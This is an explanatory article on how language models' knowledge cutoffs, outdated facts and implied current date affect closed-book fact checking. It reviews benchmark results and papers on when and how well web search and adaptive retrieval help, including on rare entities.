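Search helped GPT-5 mini because it supplied information that the model's weights lacked. Every model's weights lack information about events that happened after its developer stopped collecting training data, however famous the subject. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training data holds little or nothing.

A cutoff can mislead a closed-book check in three ways. Suppose a model's training data ends in mid-2025, and in December 2026 a user asks it to check three claims about a large port city:

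| Claim | Situation | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A storm broke the harbour wall in March 2026 | True, but the model has never met the event | It rejects a true claim |
| Anna Reyes is the mayor | True in 2025, but she has since lost office | It accepts an outdated claim |
| The next city election will be in May 2026 | True in 2025, but that election is now over | It misplaces the claim in time, because it assumes that it is still 2025 |

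### A cutoff is not a single date

Developers usually give a model's training cutoff as a single month. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (*LLMLagBench*, 2025) tested how well such dates match what models know. They chose 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 whose answers were hard to predict, such as who died in a shooting outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to search for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly.

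Claude Sonnet 4 scored an average of 1.25 on questions about events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later ones. It declined to answer 29%, 47% and 95% of the questions in those periods. The developer's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but doesn't indicate the first.

A model's knowledge of events probably declines gradually before its training data ends, because people go on writing about an event for years and the data includes only the earliest reports of events in its last few months. Pęzik and colleagues also cite evidence that recent web crawls contain a lot of old material. The algorithm divides the scores into flat stretches, so even a smooth decline would appear as one or more steps.

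Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the steps may correspond to stages of training. That may be true of some models, but at least eleven models from nine companies have their first break in the same two weeks of February 2023. So many companies are unlikely to have finished a training stage at the same time. They may have used web data that became sparser at that point, or the questions may have become harder.

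Neither the developer nor the model is a dependable guide to where the breaks fall:

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
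| gpt-oss-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

A model may not know about an event even if it happened before the training cutoff. In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) asked nine models about notable events in 22 countries. For events before 2023, which should fall within the period covered by every model's training data, accuracy for nine countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States.

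### Claiming to know after the knowledge has run out

A model that could tell where its own knowledge ends could decline to judge anything later. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Each one appears in three multiple-choice tasks:

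1. **Value.** The model picks the US inflation rate for June 2023 from 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%.
2. **Value and claim.** Each value now appears twice, once with a statement that the model knows it and once with an admission that it is guessing. One version of the prompt asks the model to recall the value and another asks it to predict it.
3. **Dated prediction.** The prompt tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and to predict the June figure, with the same paired options.

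When measuring knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would score about 27% on the remaining figures.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge of events until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Anyone who relied on those indications would have trusted guesses about events from mid-2021 to early 2023.

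The length of the gap depends partly on how its two ends are defined. Qian and colleagues placed the end of knowledge where accuracy dropped below the midpoint between its 2015–2020 level and chance, and the end of the claims where their rate dropped below half its earlier level. With lower thresholds, Llama's gap was still six to seven quarters, but GPT-4o's grew from one quarter to six.

Llama 3.3 did much better on news than on monthly figures such as average mortgage rates, since the breaks in its accuracy on LLMLagBench came in 2023. Many more web pages report a shooting in New York than one month's average mortgage rate. A single model can therefore have different effective cutoffs for different subjects.

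GPT-5 made the opposite mistake and underreported its knowledge. Both its actual knowledge and the knowledge it reported ended in the third quarter of 2024. But it also reported not knowing 46% of the earlier facts, and it picked the right value for 75% of those. Some of these reports are reasonable, because a model can favour one of four options without being sure of it. Still, in a closed-book check, GPT-5 may have useful knowledge about a claim even when it answers "I don't know".

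### Facts that have changed

A changed fact is harder to catch than a new one because the model has already learned an older answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2 7B who coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. It named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left before the model's training data ended in September 2022, so the answer was already out of date by then.

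The researchers collected dated histories of 1,342 facts about who leads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. They then tested whether signals from six models could separate facts that had changed since the training cutoff from facts that had not. Established checks based on uncertainty, consistency or correctness had ROC-AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.56, partly because they aim to detect wrong answers rather than changes. Also, years of articles about a coach can leave a model confident of his name, and his dismissal after the cutoff does not lower that confidence.

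A linear classifier trained on hidden states to detect change did much better, with ROC-AUCs of 0.80 to 0.93. It probably picked up signs that a change was due, such as the type of post or how long someone had held it, since the changes themselves came after the training data. A simpler method based on how often such facts change also worked fairly well. When each method could flag 20% of the facts for checking, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones and the simpler method found 49%.

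Facts can also change during the period the training data covers, so a model is trained on both versions. Davidson and colleagues reproduced this with their invented facts. Once a model had learned a fact, they replaced the answer in every training sentence and continued training. For example, if the original sentences named Hoibalbali as the cure for a disease, the new ones would all name another drug.

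The models switched to the new answer on open questions and almost never gave the old one. But when asked to verify a claim, they still accepted the old answer as well as the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. They point out that the new sentences didn't state that the old answer was now wrong. Real news is similar, since an article about a new mayor seldom adds that earlier statements about the old mayor have become false.

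The wording of a verification question can therefore affect whether a model catches an outdated claim. Suppose a port city changed its mayor a year before the training cutoff, and a draft still names the former mayor, Anna Reyes. The model should give the new name if asked "Who is the mayor?", which would expose the error, but it may say yes if asked "Is Anna Reyes the mayor?" If the change came after the cutoff, the model will probably confirm the draft's claim in response to either question.

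Davidson and colleagues looked for the same effect in commercial models using the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if it was a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away and faded by five weeks.

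Confusion between weeks is weaker evidence that old answers survive an update. Gemini 3 Flash confused a week with the following one about as often as with the previous one, which looks more like an imprecise memory for dates. GPT 5.4 confused weeks with earlier ones more often than with later ones, as one would expect if old answers persist.

### Refuting a claim without knowing the event

A model can sometimes reject a false claim about an event it never learned about, because the claim conflicts with facts that don't change from year to year. For example, it can reject a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people without any information about the forum's January 2024 meeting.

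Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested how often a model can do this. They had GPT-4o write false claims about eight events that GPT-4o-mini, with a cutoff of October 2023, appeared not to know about. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to judge each claim and to choose the basis for its verdict from four options. The 240 claims in their main experiment divided as follows:

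| Basis that the model reported | False claims |
|---|---|
| General knowledge of the topic | 122 |
| No reliable basis | 108 |
| Resemblance to a familiar conspiracy theory | 9 |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 |

These are the model's own reports, and the researchers did not inspect its training data. Such reports can differ greatly from what a model can answer, as GPT-5's denials about economic figures show.

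GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit its reports, but this is only modest support because both come from the same model. In a separate test, it rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7 while playing the part of various American adults. True claims about the same events averaged 4.03, almost exactly the middle of the scale. False claims averaged about 2.8 (1.27 points lower) when the model had general knowledge about them and about 3.75 (0.28 points lower) when it had no basis for judging them.

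General knowledge is more useful for refuting claims than for confirming them. A true report of a new event is at best compatible with what the model already knows, and so is a plausible false one. Even the score of 4.03 may overstate the model's ability, because some of the true claims weren't new. One was about the 2022 founding of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, and another was about a book from 1981.

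General knowledge is more useful for refuting falsehoods that repeat an old story than for refuting false details of a new one. In a larger set of 800 false claims, the model reported no basis for only 17% of those about the World Economic Forum, which was the subject of conspiracy theories long before the cutoff. The share was 55% to 63% for four other events, including the Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore.

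Plausibility seems to help less on claims from fact-checking websites and similar sources. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models, without search, on claims from before 2024 and claims from 2025. The correlation between GPT-4o's verdicts and the truth fell from 0.41 on the older claims to about zero, which is no better than guessing, on the newer ones. GPT-4o answered "Unknown" to 29% of the newer claims, up from 7.5%, but still gave a verdict on the rest. The correlation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most recent models in the test, fell less, from 0.47 to 0.29.

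A model can also judge a claim by how it is written. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a description of persuasion techniques common in misinformation, such as appeals to fear, with a reminder that using them doesn't make a claim false. For claims the model otherwise had no basis to judge, this widened the gap between true and false claims from 0.28 to 1.66 points. However, GPT-4o had written every false claim, while the true ones came from news outlets and official sources, so the model may partly have been detecting machine-written propaganda.

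Judging by style can also lead a model to reject reports that are true but dramatic. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the same description without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while its rating of false ones did not fall.

### When plausibility misleads

A model's judgment of what is plausible is least reliable when it has the date wrong. In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. When Karpathy told it the year was 2025, it responded with accusations of trickery. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that it repeatedly rejected his attempts to prove the date. It accepted the year only once it could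 search the web.

Dismissing good evidence can follow from a bad starting assumption. By the rules of probability, evidence should change the odds on a claim like this:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true / chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

A model can weigh evidence about the date correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because its starting assumption was wrong. As a made-up example, suppose a news page dated November 2025 is 100 times as likely to appear if the year really is 2025 as if someone is playing a trick. A model that starts with a 1 in 1,000 probability that it is 2025 should raise it only to about 9%, so a trick still seems more likely. A model that starts at 50% should end at about 99%.

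Treating the last period in the training data as the present is a poor starting assumption because people nearly always use a model after that data ends. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, for example, 13 months after the cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it. A model that starts with this assumption will be wrong about the date for most of the time it is in use, and every true report of a later event will look like an error, a prediction or a hoax.

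van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, explain where this assumption may come from. They gave models the beginning of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured whether the next word was more likely to be in the past tense or in the present or future. The first year in which "was" and "were" lost to "is", "are" and "will" is the model's implied present. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, it fell within 10 months of the cutoff on average.

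Stating the date in the prompt may only partly help a model judge recent claims. When van Adrichem and colleagues put a different year in the prompt, the models named that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses moved to match in only 1.7%. This shows that a model can give the right date without using it consistently. It doesn't prove that a model would keep misjudging recent claims, because choosing a verb in a short sentence is very different from judging a news report.

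Qian and colleagues found a similar split when they told models to answer as of a past date. The instruction changed how GPT-5 described its answers but had almost no effect on which answers it chose. Its claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

Gemini 3 still had trouble with dates after its release. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes the model's reasoning from February 2026. The model could search the web, and its prompt gave the date. When asked who led the US Department of War, it found news from 2026 and remarked that this "screams alternate reality or satire". For another question, it decided that the search results were almost certainly simulated and that someone was testing it. These examples come from one user, who notes that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, which it did by going along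 with search results it had judged to be fake.

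## When a claim can be checked only by looking it up

Gemini 3 accepted that the year was 2025 only once it could search the web, because nothing in its weights could settle the matter. Many claims about obscure people are in the same position. The case for searching in such cases doesn't depend on how skilled the model is at checking. It follows from what a closed-book check has to work with:

1. A closed-book check computes its result from the model's weights, the prompt and the random numbers that the software uses in sampling.
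2. For some claims, the weights and the prompt contain nothing that separates the true answer from its plausible rivals.
3. Rewording the question, sampling again or reasoning for longer adds no information about which answer is true.
4. For those claims, no closed-book check can do better than the best guess from plausibility. Doing better takes information from outside.

Let π(a) be the probability of answer a judged from general knowledge alone, such as where Welsh councillors tend to come from. The argument then fits in two lines:

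If P(a is true, given the weights and the prompt) = π(a) for every candidate a,

then P(a closed-book check picks the true answer) ≤ the largest π(a).

The second line follows because, with the weights and prompt fixed, only random sampling can change the result, and the sampling is independent of the truth. The check picks each candidate with some probability, so its chance of being right is a weighted average of the π values, which can't exceed the largest of them.

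Suppose Swansea, Cardiff, Bangor and Newport are equally plausible as Ilse Prothero's birthplace. A draft that names Swansea has a 25% chance of being right. If the model answers a verification question without seeing the draft, it will name Swansea again a quarter of the time, but that agreement leaves the draft's chance of being right at 25%. If it names Cardiff, switching to Cardiff also gives a 25% chance, as does taking a majority vote over 100 samples. A check that rejects every town would be right 75% of the time, but it would also reject the true one.

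Now suppose a search finds an article in a local newspaper that names the right town in 90% of such cases and otherwise names one of the other three at random. The town in the article has a 90% chance of being right, a level of confidence that no number of samples from the model could provide.

The four towns needn't be equally plausible. If general knowledge made Swansea 70% likely, a model that guessed Swansea would have a 70% chance of being right without knowing anything about her, but it still couldn't tell whether she was one of the exceptions.

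### Three objections

The argument is close to a truism, but its second premise, that the model never stored the fact, is hard to establish. A model may have stored a fact and failed to recall it, as GPT-5 had with most of the WikiProfile facts it missed. A failed answer therefore doesn't prove that a search is necessary. But a user usually can't tell whether a fact is missing or just unrecalled, and a search can supply it in either case.

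A model may also be able to infer a fact from others it has stored. In an example from *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), Bob's birthplace follows from knowing that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, but not from knowing only that his mother was born there. A model that had never seen Prothero's birthplace could likewise work it out from a record of where her mother's children were born. If weaker clues ruled out two of the four towns, its best guess would be right half the time. Here again the second premise is false, because the weights contain relevant information. The objection matters less for very obscure people, since text that mentions their relatives or schools is usually just as scarce.

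The third objection, that a model can decline to answer without searching, is correct and limits the conclusion. A familiarity signal can indicate that a fact is missing, but it can't supply the name of the town where Prothero was born. A model therefore needs retrieval to confirm or correct the claim about his birthplace, but it can admit that it doesn't know, or delete the claim from a draft, without retrieval.

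### Deciding when to search

Searching for every claim takes time and money, and a bad result can lead the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Adaptive retrieval* means searching only when the model seems to need it.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* tested an early method that used the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to look up the answer. The method retrieved text only if the subject's Wikipedia page views fell below a threshold. Each type of question, such as who directed a film, had its own threshold, chosen to give the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA questions correctly from memory. Always giving it a retrieved passage corrected its answers to 17% of the questions but made its answers to another 10% wrong, a net gain of 7 points. The best adaptive version, which combined retrieved passages with passages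 that GPT-3 wrote itself, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to about half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they had learned so few facts that the best policy was to retrieve nearly every time. Page views measure the popularity of a subject rather than of a particular fact about it, so this trigger misses obscure details about famous people.

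Later systems use the model's own uncertainty. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared 35 such methods using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six sets. One simple method has the model answer from memory, finds the word it was least certain about, and searches if that uncertainty is high. DRAGIN, a more elaborate system, watches for uncertain words as the model writes and may search several times. The table gives the share of right answers, with the average number of searches per question in brackets:

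| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (0) | 63.6% (0) | 31.8% (0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1) | 61.0% (1) | 37.4% (1) |
| Search if the least certain word is very uncertain | 50.6% (0.73) | 65.0% (0.22) | 37.6% (0.95) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (2.24) | 66.6% (2.06) | 45.6% (2.92) |

On TriviaQA, where the model could answer most questions without searching, the simple method did better than always searching and made about a fifth as many searches. With only 500 questions per set, differences of a point or two could be due to chance. According to the abstract, the two kinds of method are comparable in accuracy, but DRAGIN led by 8 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions combine several facts. DRAGIN was poor at predicting whether the model could answer without searching, so its lead probably came from searching repeatedly.

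### What a search decision can gain

These comparisons leave out a simple alternative, which is to run searches for a randomly chosen share of the questions. In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) tested whether using a model's confidence to choose the questions works better. Their system could give the model zero, one or five passages for each question, within a limit on the average. They tested seven combinations of question set, model and text source. When the limit was half a passage per question, giving passages to the questions with the least confident answers beat the best simple policy in all seven, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points.

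When one or more passages were allowed, the benefit depended on how often retrieval did harm. The table shows how five passages affected TriviaQA answers. In the "small pool" row, each question came with its own set of candidate passages, which usually contained the answer. In the other rows, the system searched 3.5 million Wikipedia passages.

| Model and source | Right from memory | Right with five passages | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
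|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, small pool | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. Dong and colleagues prove that, with no budget limit, perfect decisions about when to search would beat the better fixed policy by exactly the smaller of these two shares. For Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia, perfect decisions would keep the 54.1% it got right from memory and add the 14.7% that the passages corrected, for a total of 68.8%, about 13 points more than always searching. With the small pool, the largest possible gain is 3.7 points.

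The actual gain for Qwen3-8B on Wikipedia was about 5 points. Confidence predicted moderately well whether a first passage would help, with ROC-AUCs of 0.63 to 0.74, but it was almost useless for deciding between one passage and five.

A consequence of the proof, not stated in the paper, is that a system may as well search every time for rare entities that the model hardly knows. Retrieval can make an answer wrong only if the model would have answered correctly from memory. Gemma-4-12B answered 8.5% of the Arabic Wikipedia questions correctly in a single attempt, so even perfect decisions about when to search could add at most 8.5 points to the accuracy of always searching.

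Skipping searches doesn't always save time, either. The system has to generate an answer from memory before it can measure the model's confidence in it. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 to retrieve one Wikipedia passage and answer from it. The system would have to skip about 81% of searches (107/132) to take no longer than it would by always searching. When Dong and colleagues compared policies that took the same time, the confidence-based one did better in only three of the seven combinations, all of them using Wikipedia.

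### A simulated router

Aijaz and colleagues used their stored answers to estimate what a search decision could do for rare facts. In their simulation, a gate looks at one sampled answer to each question. If the answer passes, the model answers again and the system uses the second answer. Otherwise the system either declines or searches. The results for Gemma-4-12B on about 734,000 Arabic questions were:

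| Approach | Right | Confidently wrong | Hedged or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every question | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Answer if the gate passes, otherwise decline | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Answer if the gate passes, otherwise search | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The fall from 90.3% to 1.6% doesn't show that the gate would cure confident errors in practice, because the gate passes only when the sampled answer is correct. As the paper points out, the simulation never uses the labels "known", "weak" and "unknown", but it does use the answer key, which no working system would have. If none of the model's eight stored answers is right, the gate can never pass, so the simulation's design removes every error on that fact. Errors remain only where the first answer is right and the second is wrong. For a fact with six right answers out of eight, this happens 21% of the time (6/8 × 2/7).

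The 1.6% is therefore the best a gate of this kind could achieve. For a rougher but more realistic figure, suppose the gate used a confidence score with a ROC-AUC of 0.92, the value the hidden-state classifier reached for this model on the clearest cases. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a gate that passed 80% of the right answers would also pass about 13% of the wrong ones. The system would then be right on 7% of all questions and confidently wrong on 11%. That would still be a large improvement, but errors would fall eightfold instead of 56-fold, and most of the answers the system gave would be wrong.

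The 87.3% rests on a second generous assumption. The simulated search always returns the sentence from which the question was written, and the model always answers correctly if that sentence is sufficient, as it was for 87.9% of a sample. Under the same assumption, searching for every question would give 87.9% right answers and no confident errors. The gate makes the results slightly worse and avoids a search only for the 8.5% of questions it passes. The high accuracy therefore comes almost entirely from having the right sentence rather than from deciding when to search.

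### When the system doesn't search

A chatbot that can search the web may still answer from memory. On 3 January 2026, United States forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT, whose training data ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when the center asked it the same question on 5 January.

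Wired had called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center disagrees, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model within two days. It concludes that the software is inconsistent about when it searches, and it calls this a product defect because companies advertise live search as a way to get information from after the cutoff. One question asked on two dates isn't a controlled test, and both the news coverage and the software could have changed in between. Still, the cutoff alone can't explain why the answer changed.

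Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also denied the capture, and suggested that "sensational claims" about it probably came from misinformation. A company spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so gave it fewer resources. Companies don't publish how their systems make these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how common such failures are.

A model often decides whether to search from memory alone, and that decision can fail for the same reasons as other closed-book checks. Since a change after the training cutoff doesn't lower the model's confidence in its old answer, a model that searches only when it is uncertain would tend to miss events like Maduro's capture. Always searching for officeholders, prices and reports of recent events would catch more of these changes, but many of the searches would be unnecessary.

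### When the search finds little or the wrong thing

Searching helps most with rare entities, but it also fails most often on them. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested both effects on *entity linking*, which means matching a name in a text to the right database entry. For one 8-billion-parameter model, retrieval improved results by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for entities with sparse database records. Reasoning without retrieval had no significant effect on rare entities, as the information argument would predict if the models had never learned about them. But with retrieval, 72% of the remaining errors came from failing to find the right text.

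A lookup sometimes fails because the source doesn't cover the entity. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) examined 1,200 failures by a system that answers questions about pictures using Wikipedia and Wikidata. In 26% of them the entity was missing from those sources, and in another 12% it was there but the search missed it. The system's accuracy was 74% for subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month and 41% for those with fewer than 100. The paper attributes this gap to the sources because a second system had a similar one. That isn't conclusive, since both systems could also be worse at finding or recognising rare subjects.

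Search tools can also fail on rare entities. Many use a *dense retriever*, a trained model that turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reviews evidence that dense retrievers work mainly for entities common in their training data, and that they do much worse on simple questions about entities than BM25, an older method that matches words. Rare names can differ by only a few letters, and *RPDR* (2026) describes dense retrievers that match a common part of a name, such as "John", and miss the rest. A search for Ilse Prothero could easily return a page about some other Prothero.

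Retrieving the wrong page can lead a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly. On PopQA, the top passage contained the right answer for 42% of all questions, but for only 14% of those that GPT-3 got right without retrieval and wrong with it. Joren and colleagues had a model judge whether the retrieved text was *sufficient*, meaning that it allowed a definite and plausible answer to the question. When it wasn't, leading models of 2024 such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. Using both the sufficiency judgement and the model's confidence to decide when to abstain raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points.

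A sufficiency check can't catch a page about the wrong person. If another Ilse Prothero was born in Bristol and the search returns her biography, the text gives a definite and plausible answer, so it counts as sufficient even though the answer is wrong. A checker would have to compare other details, such as dates and occupations, but there may be few to compare for an obscure councillor.

Search results can also make a model less likely to abstain when it can't answer a question. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on answerable questions and similar unanswerable ones, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised the average share of right answers from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered correct abstention from about 54% to 48%. Without one small model, Hermes 3 3B, the drop in abstention was only about 2.5 points.

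The content of the search results mattered much more. On unanswerable questions, the models abstained less than 20% of the time when every result seemed to support some answer, and about 90% of the time or more when every result indicated that the question had no answer. Results of the second kind made up only 13% to 22% of what the searches returned, because people seldom publish pages saying that something is unknown. Adding a few examples of good abstentions to the prompt raised correct abstention from 50% to 63% across six models, while right answers fell from 71% to 70%.

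Jung and Gonen note informally, without measuring it, that current chatbots often abstain on invented names after a search, probably because the search returns nothing. An empty search is weaker evidence against a claim about an obscure subject than against one about a famous subject. Suppose a set of drafts mentions 100 awards, 20 of them invented, and a search finds a page for half of the real awards and none of the invented ones. Deleting every award without a result would remove 40 real awards and 20 invented ones. If the search found 99% of the real awards, the same rule would remove only about one real award.

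They expect the problem to be worse in languages other than English, where a search may find too little about things that do exist. They also expect models to keep inventing details about rare terms that return a few search results. Some organisations can't let a model search at all because of privacy, security or cost, particularly in fields such as health and national security. A model used there can still decline to give Prothero's birthplace, but it can't look up the town if it never learned it.
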